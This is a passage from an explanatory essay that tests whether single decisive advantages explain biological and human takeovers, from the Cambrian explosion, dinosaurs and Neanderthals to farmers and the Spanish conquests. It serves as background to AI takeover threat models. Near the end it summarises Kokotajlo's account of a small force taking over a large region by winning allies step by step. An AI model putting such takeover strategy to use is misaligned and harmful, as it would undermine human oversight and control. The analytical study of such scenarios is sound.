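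Smith and Harper combine several of these proposals. In their account, the sea rose early in the Cambrian and flooded continents that erosion had worn flat. The flooding washed calcium and phosphate into the water and greatly enlarged the area of sunlit sea floor below the reach of ordinary waves. Calcium may have made skeletons easier to build, and phosphate is a nutrient. Animals that burrowed, swam or built skeletons then changed conditions for other animals, which led to further changes. Chipman similarly describes a cascade of linked events, each with many causes, in *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*.

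The combined account explains why so many single causes seemed plausible, but Smith and Harper do not measure how much each link contributed. An account with so many interacting parts could also fit almost any order of events. Smith and Harper reject a single cause, but they do name the rising sea as a probable trigger. If they are right, one outside event started the burst, but every animal in shallow water could have benefited from it.

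Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, asked whether evolution was unusually fast in the Cambrian. Fossils of undoubted animals go back into the preceding period, the Ediacaran, and include a sponge described in 2024. Guo and colleagues used a dated family tree of 16 animal phyla to estimate how fast 203 genes and 2,232 physical characters had changed along its branches. They also separately analysed the characters related to development, feeding, movement, the nervous system and the likelihood of fossilisation.

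Genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and physical characters changed fastest between the late Ediacaran and the very beginning of the Cambrian. No peak was confined to the Cambrian. Change sped up first in characters related to development. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the novelty came before the great increase in species and ways of living, which built on it. The pattern for physical characters changed little across three competing sets of dates, but the pattern for genes varied more.

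At their peak, the rates were generally about ten times the background level, although the branch leading to arthropods (which include insects and crabs) reached about 90 times the average. Hanson thought small changes would still dominate within a factor of ten, and on these estimates even the best-known burst in animal history falls mostly within that range. The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues have no confidence in the slowdown that follows the peak. They chose species to resolve the oldest branches of the tree, which can make later evolution look slower than it was.

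### Did the dinosaurs beat their rivals?

The many phyla of the Cambrian mostly survived alongside one another, whereas in a takeover one group seems to lose. Dinosaurs appear in the fossil record about 230 million years ago, in the Late Triassic. For roughly 30 million years they shared the land with the crocodile-line archosaurs, a varied group of reptiles whose only living members are crocodiles and their close relatives. Dinosaurs became dominant after a mass extinction about 201 million years ago.

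Older accounts held that the dinosaurs drove out their rivals because they had a superior trait, such as upright legs or a more active metabolism. In 1983 the palaeontologist Michael Benton proposed instead that they took advantage of extinctions that had removed their rivals. If the older accounts were right, the dinosaurs should have gained ground steadily throughout the Late Triassic while their rivals lost it, whereas under Benton's proposal they should have remained a minor group until the rivals disappeared.

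In 2008, Stephen Brusatte, Benton and colleagues compared dinosaurs with crocodile-line animals, measuring how varied each group's skeletons were and how fast their skeletal features had changed. In the Late Triassic, the crocodile-line animals had the wider range of forms, and the two groups had evolved at indistinguishable rates. They concluded that the dinosaurs owed their rise mainly to historical accident rather than to long competition or general superiority.

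Other measurements agree with this picture. According to *The macroecology of Mesozoic dinosaurs*, a 2024 review, dinosaurs also had fewer species than their rivals in the Late Triassic, and their range of forms became wider than their rivals' only in the Early Jurassic, after the extinction. *Morphological and biomechanical disparity of crocodile-line archosaurs following the end-Triassic extinction* (Stubbs, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that the lower jaws of crocodile-line animals varied greatly in shape and mechanics until that extinction and less after it. *Locomotion and the early Mesozoic success of Archosauromorpha* compares limb bones. The two groups evolved many of the same limb shapes over the whole period but seldom had them at the same time, so they may not have been competing for the same ways of life.

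This evidence counts strongly against a steady takeover, but it concerns variety, and a group with only a few body forms might still be the better competitor wherever it lives. Competition could also have caused the differences in limb shape, if animals that resembled their rivals too closely died out.

In 2024, Martin Qvarnström and colleagues reported what they had learned about animals' diets from hundreds of fossil droppings and other remains of digested food. The remains came from five groups of animals that had lived at successive times in what is now Poland. They became larger and more varied over time, and the researchers inferred that dinosaurs had taken over in stages. Omnivorous relatives of the dinosaurs first replaced some other animals, and small dinosaurs that ate insects, fish or mixed diets followed. Climate change then altered the vegetation. Large plant-eating dinosaurs,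 which could eat a broader range of plants than earlier herbivores, spread, and the meat-eaters grew larger in response.

A broad diet may therefore have given the dinosaurs an advantage, but its value depended on a change in the plants. This explanation combines Benton's idea of opportunity with the older idea of superiority, and the evidence for it comes from a single region. According to the 2024 review, it remains unclear how the dinosaurs came to dominate after the extinction. The crocodile line also survived the dinosaurs' success. Stubbs, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological opportunity and the rise and fall of crocodylomorph evolutionary innovation*, found that the variety of skulls and jaws among crocodiles and their extinct relatives peaked in the Cretaceous, tens of millions of years after the dinosaurs had supposedly defeated them.

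### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods are two-shelled sea animals that look like clams but are not closely related to them. They were abundant until a mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. Afterwards, clams and other bivalves became far more diverse. The two groups feed in similar ways and often live in similar places, so the shift became a textbook example of competitive replacement.

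In 1980 Gould and C. Bradford Calloway disputed it. They compared how many kinds of each group existed over time, and found that the two groups followed similar patterns before the extinction, rather than one gradually declining as the other grew. They argued that the extinction had reset the numbers, and that the two groups were like "ships that pass in the night". But their evidence consisted of totals, and a group's total can remain constant while its members die out and new ones appear rapidly.

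In 2015, Lee Hsiang Liow, Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik went beyond totals by estimating the rates at which brachiopods and bivalves had originated and died out since the Cambrian. They also estimated the chance that each group would be preserved as fossils. They then used equations that include random fluctuations to test whether changes in one rate tended to come before changes in another. They found that changes in bivalve extinction tended to come before changes in the origination of brachiopods, as one would expect if the loss of bivalves made room for new brachiopods. They concluded that the histories of the two groups were not independent.

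Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) question this reading in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*. (This is Zhen Guo, not the Zhiqing Guo who led the work on early animals.) In the 2015 analysis, brachiopod extinctions also seemed to cause new brachiopods to originate. If a mass extinction strikes both groups and both then recover, each group's losses will precede the other's recovery even if the two never interact.

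Zhen Guo's team assembled more than 330,000 fossil records, covering 2,484 genera of bivalves and 3,427 of brachiopods. For the Permian to the Jurassic, they checked names and dates in detail and used a statistical model in which the rates at which a group's genera appeared and went extinct could depend on its own diversity, the other group's diversity, the number of predators and conditions such as sea temperature. If the groups competed, more bivalve genera should have meant fewer new brachiopod genera or more brachiopod extinctions.

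In the model, fewer new brachiopods appeared when bivalves were more diverse, but Zhen Guo and colleagues attribute this to the recovery that follows any mass extinction, not to competition. Fewer new bivalves appeared at those times too, and the relationship disappeared in periods without a mass extinction. Brachiopods had died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves in the end-Permian extinction, which eliminated several major brachiopod subgroups. The subgroups that survived or arose later regained Permian levels of diversity by the Middle to Late Jurassic, when bivalves were plentiful.

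The bivalves did have one advantage after the extinction, when the sea became extremely hot. They diversified immediately, while the brachiopods began to recover about two million years later and diversified mostly as the water cooled. New kinds of brachiopod appeared at a low rate when temperatures were high, but the heat did not seem to hold back the bivalves.

Competition may still have occurred locally. In one cage experiment, mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially where predators could not reach them. Counts of genera can miss such effects, and *Interspecific interactions through 2 million years* explains that palaeontologists usually have to infer interactions between extinct species. Predators are another possible cause of the brachiopods' decline, though *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution* notes that there is little direct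 evidence of which animals preyed on which. Most of today's gap in diversity between the groups also developed much later, when bivalves diversified rapidly from the Cretaceous onwards and brachiopods did not. Nobody has explained that difference, so the bivalves may have been superior in some way that the end-Permian evidence doesn't capture.

### Surviving a crisis and winning in ordinary times

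Heat tolerance can save a group in a hot sea but help it little in a cool one. Mammals show on a larger scale how a group's success can depend on its environment. They lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and the largest known from that time weighed about as much as a badger. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, all the dinosaurs except birds died out. Within a million years, some mammals in what is now Colorado weighed more than 40 kilograms.

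Fur, milk and warm blood cannot by themselves explain this burst, because mammals had them throughout the long period when they stayed small. If these traits had made mammals superior to dinosaurs in ordinary times, mammals should have gained ground before the impact. Biologists usually attribute their survival to small bodies that needed little food, shelter in burrows or water, and diets that did not depend on fresh leaves. Their small size, which had probably reflected their restricted place in the world, became an advantage when food ran short.

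Birds, lizards, turtles and crocodiles also survived the crisis, and the dinosaurs' absence gave them an opportunity too. Mammals supplied most of the new large land animals afterwards, perhaps because of their fur, milk and warm blood, or because of their teeth or something else. Any such advantage over the other survivors is part of the explanation, but it could have its full effect only once the dinosaurs were gone.

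Jablonski published evidence in 1986 that traits that help a group last in ordinary times need not protect it in a mass extinction. Among North American clams and snails from the last part of the Cretaceous, groups normally lasted longer if they had many species, or larvae that drifted and fed in the open sea. These traits made no clear difference in the mass extinction that followed, when groups that as a whole were spread over a wide area survived better. If this is typical, the survivors of a mass extinction are not simply the best competitors of the preceding period, and the burst of change that follows is poor evidence that they were.

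### Innovations that arose only once

Some innovations seem to have no rivals. All known life shares one genetic code, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from one ancestor with a complex cell. An innovation that arose only once and spread across the world looks like the clearest case of a decisive advantage. There are three possible explanations for why it is unique, and not all of them imply that being first brought a lasting lead.

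The first is that the step was extremely improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter gave this idea a mathematical form in 1983. As *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) puts it, a step is "hard" if it is against the odds within the time available. If intelligent life requires *n* hard steps in sequence, the probability of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all of them happen within the habitable time *T*, the average time of the last step is

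nT / (n + 1).

That is half of the habitable time for one step, two thirds for two and 80% for four. Humans arrived about 70% to 80% of the way through the time Earth can support complex life, which would fit two to four hard steps. The five hard steps that writers most often propose are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They are also spaced fairly evenly, as the theory predicts.

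Mills and colleagues reply that the timing could have another cause. Complex cells, animals and humans all need oxygen, and for about the first half of Earth's history the air contained almost none. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53% to 59% of its present level, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. On this view, each step may have been likely once conditions allowed it. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps theory, and the even spacing of five events is weak evidence for either side.

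The second explanation is that the first holder shut out later ones. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) studied the ability to live on light, which evolved twice. One system uses chlorophyll, and the other uses retinal, a simpler pigment in a small protein. They modelled how much energy each system yields for the light it receives and for the protein it requires. Chlorophyll did better in dim light and retinal in bright light, with the crossover at about 5% of the brightest light they modelled. That crossover is close to the light level above which retinal is unusually common in the real ocean.

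A third system would at first do worse than chlorophyll in dim light and worse than retinal in bright light, so it would probably disappear before evolution could improve it. The same reasoning seems to rule out the second system too, unless it could do something the first could not. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal came first. It supplies energy but cannot drive the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter. An early chlorophyll system could do both, so it could survive while it was still inefficient. They infer this order from the model, because fossils do not show which system is older.

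An innovation can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Mills and colleagues take this idea from Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains, who call it "pulling up the ladder". Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, but photosynthesis later filled the air with it, and living things now consume loose organic matter that might otherwise give rise to new life. Life may therefore be unable to originate again, even if it first arose easily.

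This explanation gives the most support to a lasting first-mover advantage. The first lineage need not have had a better design than later ones would have had. It kept its position because it had time to improve and fill the available space before any other lineage started, and in the use of light the lead has lasted billions of years. But the lead protects it only against newcomers that depend on the same resources in the same way, as the success of chlorophyll shows. The lead also belongs to a whole group of descendants with many later improvements, so it is not evidence that the original step was large.

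The third explanation is that the innovation arose several times but the other cases left no trace. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, argued that this is common. He compared 23 innovations that biologists regard as unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. The supposedly unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before 540 million years ago, the period from which the least evidence survives. He also looked at groups that had independently gained an innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to hunt. Between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out.

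A living amoeba, *Paulinella*, shows how evidence that something evolved more than once might vanish. The ancestors of plants and many algae became able to photosynthesise more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium, and there are now over 500,000 species of land plants alone. *Paulinella* did much the same with another bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and biologists know of three *Paulinella* species that photosynthesise. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, it would look as if photosynthesis had been acquired this way only once.

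A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose ten lineages independently gain an innovation, and each has a 10% chance of leaving living descendants. If at least one does, there is a 59% chance that only one does. In that case, biologists would see one origin when there were actually ten, and the surviving lineage might owe its position to the same early luck that shapes the survivors in Budd and Mann's model.

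*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports Vermeij's view that the age pattern almost certainly reflects the difficulty of telling unique from repeated evolution over such long spans. But old innovations might also be unique because their holders have had the longest time to shut out others, or because the earliest steps really were the hardest. Vermeij's comparison does not prove that lost evidence is the main reason, though other evidence could help to separate the three explanations.

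| Why did it arise only once? | Did being first bring a lasting lead? | What would support this explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| The step was improbable | Yes, but mainly because no rival appeared | No partial or failed versions, even where the resource was free |
| The first holder shut out others | Yes, against rivals with the same way of life | New versions that arise where the holder is absent and fail where it is present |
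| The other cases left no trace | Not necessarily, since the survivor may have been neither first nor best | Extinct lineages with a separate version of the innovation |

For complex cells, some of this evidence may already exist. Palaeontologists have found many fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic eon (2.5 billion to 540 million years ago) that look like complex cells but are hard to place on the tree of life. Mills and colleagues suggest that some may come from separate mergers of simple cells. If so, complex cells evolved more than once, but the fossils would still not show what happened to the other lineages. The biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle think that several such lineages may have existed, but they call it "ecologically naive" to think that our own ancestors drove the rest to extinction.

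## When one human group displaced another, did a single advantage decide it?

Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread from Africa into Europe. Farmers later displaced hunter-gatherers across most of Europe, and in the sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. Historians and archaeologists have at times credited each outcome to one advantage, such as better brains, farming or steel weapons. The human record is more recent and more detailed than the fossil record of other animals, so we can examine more closely whether one advantage decided these outcomes and whether the winners' lead lasted.

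### A mutation for modern behaviour?

The archaeologist Richard Klein has made the best-known case for a single cause of the modern human expansion, which includes the rise of the Cro-Magnons that Yudkowsky cited in 1998. Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002) sets out his evidence. People with modern skeletons camped in caves on the southern coast of South Africa from about 120,000 to 60,000 years ago. They made good stone tools, built fires and hunted eland, a large but docile antelope. But they almost never hunted dangerous buffalo, didn't fish, rarely made bone tools and left no indisputable art. People who lived in the same caves 20,000 years ago did all of these things.

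Klein thought the change happened in East Africa about 45,000 years ago. Human brains had reached their full size at least 130,000 years ago, so he proposed that a mutation had changed how the brain was organised and perhaps made modern speech possible. He also compared two migrations. Modern-looking Africans moved into the Middle East around 100,000 years ago, but retreated when the climate cooled and left the area to the Neanderthals. When Africans who behaved in modern ways reached Europe about 60,000 years later, the Neanderthals vanished. Klein said that if the mutation had arisen in Europe instead, the Neanderthals would have survived and the Africans would have disappeared.

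His hypothesis therefore makes all four claims: a concentrated change, a single step, a victory caused by that step, and a permanent lead. He admitted that nobody could test the mutation directly, because skulls don't show how a brain was organised. But archaeologists could refute him by finding many artefacts of a modern kind that were clearly much older than 45,000 years, or signs of a sudden change in population that could explain the new behaviour. Klein (1995) had already listed some evidence that didn't fit well, including signs that some Africans behaved in modern ways more than 90,000 years ago.

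In 2000, the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks assembled much more evidence of this kind in a paper summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006). They argued that blades, bone tools, long-distance trade, pigments and art all appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These innovations turned up at sites far apart in space and time, which suggested that Africans had accumulated them gradually, starting 250,000 to 300,000 years ago.

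Klein was not persuaded. He pointed out that some finely made bone harpoons from a 90,000-year-old site in Congo were less worn than the animal bones around them, so they might have slipped down from younger layers. He thought a few exceptional pieces could not outweigh the many simpler artefacts. In 2000 he asked for large numbers of highly patterned objects from sealed, deeply layered deposits as evidence.

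Later finds have come close to meeting that standard. In 2010, Pierre-Jean Texier and colleagues described 270 pieces of ostrich eggshell from Diepkloof, a rock shelter in South Africa, that people had engraved with a few repeated patterns about 60,000 years ago. In 2021, another team dated shell beads from a Moroccan cave to at least 142,000 years ago. An earlier date for the mutation could fit these finds, but the mutation would then no longer coincide with the burst it was meant to explain.

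Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed decades of archaeological research in Africa and found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviour appeared. Different innovations appeared in different regions, lasted for a time and disappeared. These disappearances also count against a steady build-up, as do the long periods of little cumulative progress that Scerri and Will note. They think population size and contact between populations explain more of the pattern than any change in the brain.

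Genetics is also a problem for Klein. All living peoples have full language and symbolic culture, but in 2017 Carina Schlebusch and colleagues estimated that the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoe-San began to diverge from everyone else's 260,000 to 350,000 years ago. A mutation that arose 45,000 years ago would have had to reach every population by interbreeding. This could have happened, since the populations did mix, but it is simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had the capacity.

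### The rise and fall of FOXP2

For a few years geneticists seemed to have found Klein's mutation. In 2001 researchers at Oxford reported that people with a damaged copy of the gene *FOXP2* had severe trouble with speech and language. In 2002 a group in Germany reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two changes, and that the pattern of variation around the gene suggested a recent *selective sweep*. When a useful mutation spreads in such a sweep, neighbouring DNA spreads with it, which leaves unusually little variation around the gene. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* reported that the finding supported Klein.

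The first evidence against this idea came in 2007, when researchers found both changes in Neanderthal DNA. The simplest explanation is that the changes are older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. If so, they cannot have given modern humans an advantage over Neanderthals.

Later research has undermined the evidence for a recent sweep too. The 2002 analysis used DNA from only 20 people, most of them of Eurasian descent, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language*. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) examined hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no sign of recent selection on the gene. They concluded that the make-up of the original sample had produced the signal. When a sample contains many people from one branch of humanity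 and few from the others, that branch's history can look like the effect of selection.

*FOXP2* matters for speech, and mice with the two human changes to the gene learn differently from other mice. But a fault in the gene can disrupt speech even if the gene's latest change didn't create speech. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* mentions another variant, in the DNA that regulates *FOXP2*, that nearly all living people have but Neanderthals lacked. The paper suggests that language may rest on changes in several genes, each with a fairly subtle effect. If so, no single genetic change gave modern humans language.

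### The longer record of skulls and brains

Two studies from 2026 examine the course of human evolution over a much longer period. They don't test Klein's hypothesis directly, because he proposed a change in the brain's organisation, not in its size or the shape of the skull.

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared 63 fossil skulls with 24 recent ones. In the lineage leading to modern humans, an unbiased random walk best explained the main change in braincase shape, with 96% of the statistical support, while steady directional selection had less than 4%. Stasis or random walks also best explained the other measurements, and punctuated equilibrium had almost no support. But Hubbe and Harvati had to sort the skulls into six successive groups for the modern human lineage and five for the Neanderthals, which left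 only four or five steps to analyse. When they dropped or merged groups in the Neanderthal lineage, punctuated equilibrium and a pull towards an optimum became the best explanations, so the results are a weak basis for choosing between a burst and a random walk.

*Through Time and Across Traits* relies instead on brain volume, for which the record is better. One analysis of 233 specimens found two phases of stasis and two of increase, with the first increase beginning about two million years ago. Another estimated that 64% to 88% of the growth in brain size happened within lineages rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. This means that competition between species was not the main source of large brains. Brain volume has fallen since the end of the last ice age, while technology has advanced very quickly.

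### How toolkits can grow in bursts

Even if the archaeological burst was real, it need not have had a biological cause. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, built a model in which the number of tools a population knows rises in bursts without any change in brains or climate.

Each person in a population of size *N* has a small chance *p* per time step of making a "lucky leap", a major invention that does not follow from existing tools. Each leap makes a random number of related tools worth inventing, as the bow did for quivers and better arrowheads. People also forget tools, and the chance of losing any given tool is *q*/*N* per time step, because a larger population is less likely to forget. When people lose a leap, they also lose its related tools.

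The population gains *pN* leaps per time step on average and loses *nq*/*N*, where *n* is the number it already has. The two balance when

n = N²p / q.

Kolodny and colleagues call the size of the toolkit at this balance the cultural carrying capacity. It grows with the square of the population, so a population that grows by 40% can eventually sustain almost twice as many leaps. Halving the rate of loss would double the number of leaps.

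Ordinary leaps produce small bursts. In one simulation, the toolkit settled at about 480 tools, and each leap made between 1 and 21 related tools possible. Counting the leap itself, an average leap added 12 tools, or 2.5% of the toolkit, and the largest added less than 5%. These additions appear as steps in the record, but the toolkit soon returns to its former size as other tools are lost.

Large bursts come from a much rarer kind of leap that changes *N* or *q* itself. A better way of getting food may let the land support more people, while writing may reduce how much they forget. The toolkit then grows until it levels off at a larger size. In the simulations, each food-related innovation of this kind multiplied the population by 1.2 to 1.6, which multiplies the number of leaps the population can sustain by roughly 1.4 to 2.6.

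An innovation that raises the carrying capacity comes closer to a decisive advantage than one that only leads to related tools. The group that has it grows and gains a lasting ability to invent and remember more. But the innovation is only one tool, and the visible burst that follows may consist of hundreds of ordinary inventions. Whether that counts as one large step depends on whether we ask what started the burst or what it consisted of.

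The model also contains only one population, so it cannot show whether neighbours would copy an innovation or be displaced by the group that had it. The group's lead may not last either, because a population that forgets the innovation shrinks to its former size and loses many of its other tools. Kolodny and colleagues chose the sizes of the jumps to make their graphs clear, not to match archaeological data, and researchers still disagree about how closely real toolkits depend on population size. But the model does provide one reply to Klein. His mutation would correspond to an increase in *p*, and an increase in *N* or a fall in *q* would produce much the same burst.

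### Did modern humans outcompete the Neanderthals?

Klein thought that smarter, more numerous newcomers took the best food and shelter until the Neanderthals dwindled away. Others have proposed that Neanderthals had narrower diets, worse weapons, smaller social networks or less capacity for language.

In 2014 the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed eleven such explanations, most of which assumed that modern humans were superior. They found that the archaeological evidence did not support a sharp difference in ability. Neanderthals hunted large animals skilfully, ate small game and plants in some places, glued stone points to handles and used pigments. Villa and Roebroeks also criticised archaeologists for usually comparing Neanderthals with the later modern humans of Ice Age Europe instead of with the Neanderthals' contemporaries in Africa. This is a serious fault because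 technology can change greatly without any change in the brain, as it has since our great-grandparents' time.

Similar tools don't prove equal ability, however. *Expanding the causal menu* argues that archaeologists largely agree that the groups differed in technology and symbolic culture, even if they dispute the details. And a difference in survival or birth rates too small for archaeologists to detect could decide the outcome over several thousand years.

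Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether any difference was necessary. They imagined two regions, Africa and Europe, with the second including the eastern Mediterranean. Each holds a fixed number of bands of hunter-gatherers. At first, all the bands in Africa are modern humans and all those in Europe are Neanderthals. The simulation then repeats these steps:

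1. One randomly chosen band dies out.
2. A copy of another band from the same region takes its place, whichever species that band belongs to.
3. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe. If it happens to be the one chosen to fill an empty place, it settles there; otherwise it dies out.

In the model, neither species is better at surviving or at filling empty places. Yet if migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always disappear eventually. Modern humans may die out in Europe many times, but more will arrive from Africa. Neanderthals cannot return once their last band has gone, because they have no population elsewhere. With 100 bands in Europe, each newly settled African band has only about a 1% chance that its descendants will take over the region, but new bands keep arriving until one succeeds.

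If migration runs in both directions and people in both regions are equally likely to migrate, modern humans still have the better odds as long as Africa has more people. The odds are roughly the square of the ratio between the populations, so an African population twice as large gives odds of about four to one. With ten times as many bands in Africa, a Neanderthal band would have to be 100 times as likely to migrate as an African one for the two species to have equal chances.

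Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether chance alone would have been too slow. They assumed that the species coexisted for 12,000 years and that 5,000 people lived in Europe in bands of 50. Under those assumptions, they would reject the model only if the average territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They found the same limit for 50,000 people in groups of 500 and concluded that the model fits a wide range of plausible conditions.

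Both examples use 100 groups, and the result depends heavily on that number because, in the model, the number of times each territory must change hands grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. If the 70,000 people at the top of the estimated range had lived in bands of 50, there would have been 1,400 bands, and each territory would have had to change hands about every 36 years. The result also depends on the length of the overlap, which Tom Higham and colleagues estimated in 2014 at only 2,600 to 5,400 years in Europe. With 5,000 years and 100 bands, the limit falls from 500 years to a little over 200. Chance is still a possible explanation, but a less plausible one if the bands were small and numerous or the overlap was short.

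Some of the model's assumptions are plainly false, and Kolodny and Feldman acknowledge that differences between the species very probably affected their survival. They claim that in such small populations, an advantage of about 0.01% or less would have had little effect compared with chance. If the contacts were local and involved only hundreds or thousands of people, even an advantage of 0.1% or 1% might have made little difference for part of the process. Under those conditions, the Neanderthals could have had a slight advantage and still been replaced.

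They also propose a way to tell chance from selection. If modern humans had a strong advantage, their numbers in Europe should have kept rising once they were well established. Under chance alone, they could have become fairly common and then declined. *Tracking the emergence of the Upper Palaeolithic in western Asia and Europe* reports evidence of at least two waves of modern humans, the first between 54,000 and 43,000 years ago. Ancient DNA indicates that some people of the first wave left few or no descendants among later Europeans. So being a modern human did not guarantee success, although we don't know how common these early groups became or whether a cold spell killed them.

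*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* drops an assumption that Kolodny and Feldman keep, that the two species competed for the same places. It argues that Neanderthals could have died out even without such competition, because small populations suffer from inbreeding, bad luck and a shortage of mates (an example of an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when there are too few of them). But Neanderthals had lived in small populations since about 400,000 years ago, so this account also has to explain why they survived for so long.

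*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, from 2025, drops the assumption that Neanderthals and modern humans did not interbreed. In the model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join a Neanderthal population, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost all the genes come from the newcomers. On this account, modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals rather than beating them. Geneticists have now found Neanderthal genes in everyone with ancestry from outside Africa, contrary to Klein's 2002 claim that nobody alive had them. *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* reports that the Neanderthal share has stayed at about 2.5% for over 40,000 years.

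In 2020, the physicist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across a map with a changing climate. He could reproduce the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. His result supports the view that modern humans were superior, but the neutral model shows that the Neanderthals' disappearance alone doesn't prove it.

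Modern humans are the only surviving human species, but this is poor evidence that a single advantage decided the outcome. Even in the neutral model they have an advantage of a kind, because their population is larger and has a steady supply of migrants. That may have been due more to the size of Africa than to anything its people had invented. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the burst of new tools and art in Europe may have resulted from the expansion and from contact between the species, rather than causing the expansion.

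### How far did farmers replace foragers?

Farming is a better candidate for a decisive advantage, because it lets the same land feed many more people. If 100 farmers settle beside 1,000 foragers, and the farmers' numbers grow by 1% a year while the foragers' stay the same, the two groups will be equal in size after about 230 years. Even without winning any fights, the farmers will outnumber the foragers ten to one after about 460 years.

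The spread of farming does not show that farmers replaced anyone, because other people could adopt it. Archaeologists argued for decades over whether farmers had moved across Europe or local foragers had copied their neighbours. Ancient DNA can tell the two possibilities apart, because the first farmers in Europe came from what is now Turkey and were genetically very different from the local foragers.

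In the Middle East, where farming began more than 11,000 years ago, the idea of farming spread further than the people who first practised it. In 2016 Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found that the early farmers of the southern Levant and of the Zagros mountains in Iran descended largely from the foragers of their own regions and were genetically very different from each other, so no single group had used farming to take over the area.

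Migrating farmers brought farming to Europe. They had reached the Aegean by about 8,500 years ago but did not settle Britain until about 6,000 years ago, roughly 100 generations later. In 2017, Mark Lipson and colleagues analysed DNA from 180 early farmers from Hungary, Germany and Spain. The earliest farmers in Hungary and Germany had a small share of forager ancestry, but that share rose over the following centuries as the two populations mixed, and it reached a fifth or more in many later groups. In 2013, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues found that fishers and foragers were still burying their dead in the same cave as farmers, near Hagen in Germany, some 2,000 years after farming had arrived in the region.

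The outcome varied greatly from place to place. Selina Brace and colleagues reported in 2019 that incoming farmers had almost entirely replaced the foragers in Britain. But Iñigo Olalde and colleagues found in 2025 that in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, about half of people's ancestry still came from foragers up to 3,000 years later than in most of Europe. Women from farming communities seem to have joined the local groups. Farming was probably much less of an advantage there because the fishing and hunting were good and the land was poorly suited to early crops.

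The evidence that farmers prevailed because of their advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence in the Neanderthal case. But that advantage combined several crops and animals with storage, pottery and settled houses, which people had developed over thousands of years rather than in a single step.

The lead of the first farming populations also lasted much less time than farming itself. About 4,500 years ago, people with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea spread into western Europe. In Britain, they and their descendants replaced about 90% of the gene pool within a few centuries, according to a 2018 study by Olalde and colleagues. The earlier farmers, who had thoroughly displaced Britain's foragers, had held the island for only about 1,500 years, and the newcomers farmed too.

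### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Spanish conquests took years instead of millennia, and participants on both sides left written accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, used the conquests in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts to argue that a small force can take over a large region without overwhelmingly better technology.

His first example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people. The second is Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, captured its emperor at a meeting and later took its capital. The third is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

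Kokotajlo argues that technology helped but could not have been enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Some of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had never met such an enemy.

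In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process. An invader wins a small victory, gains allies from it and uses them to win a larger one, so he never has to be stronger than all his opponents at once. This describes what happened in Mexico well, but it also means that much of the strength that won the war came from the invaders' allies.

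**Weapons and horses.** Steel swords and armour gave the Spaniards a large advantage in close combat, and the people of the Americas had no horses to meet a cavalry charge. The historian Camilla Townsend argues that this technological gap was central to the conquest. But horses were much less useful in a city of canals or in narrow mountain valleys, where the Inca ruler Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Many Spaniards in Mexico also exchanged their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

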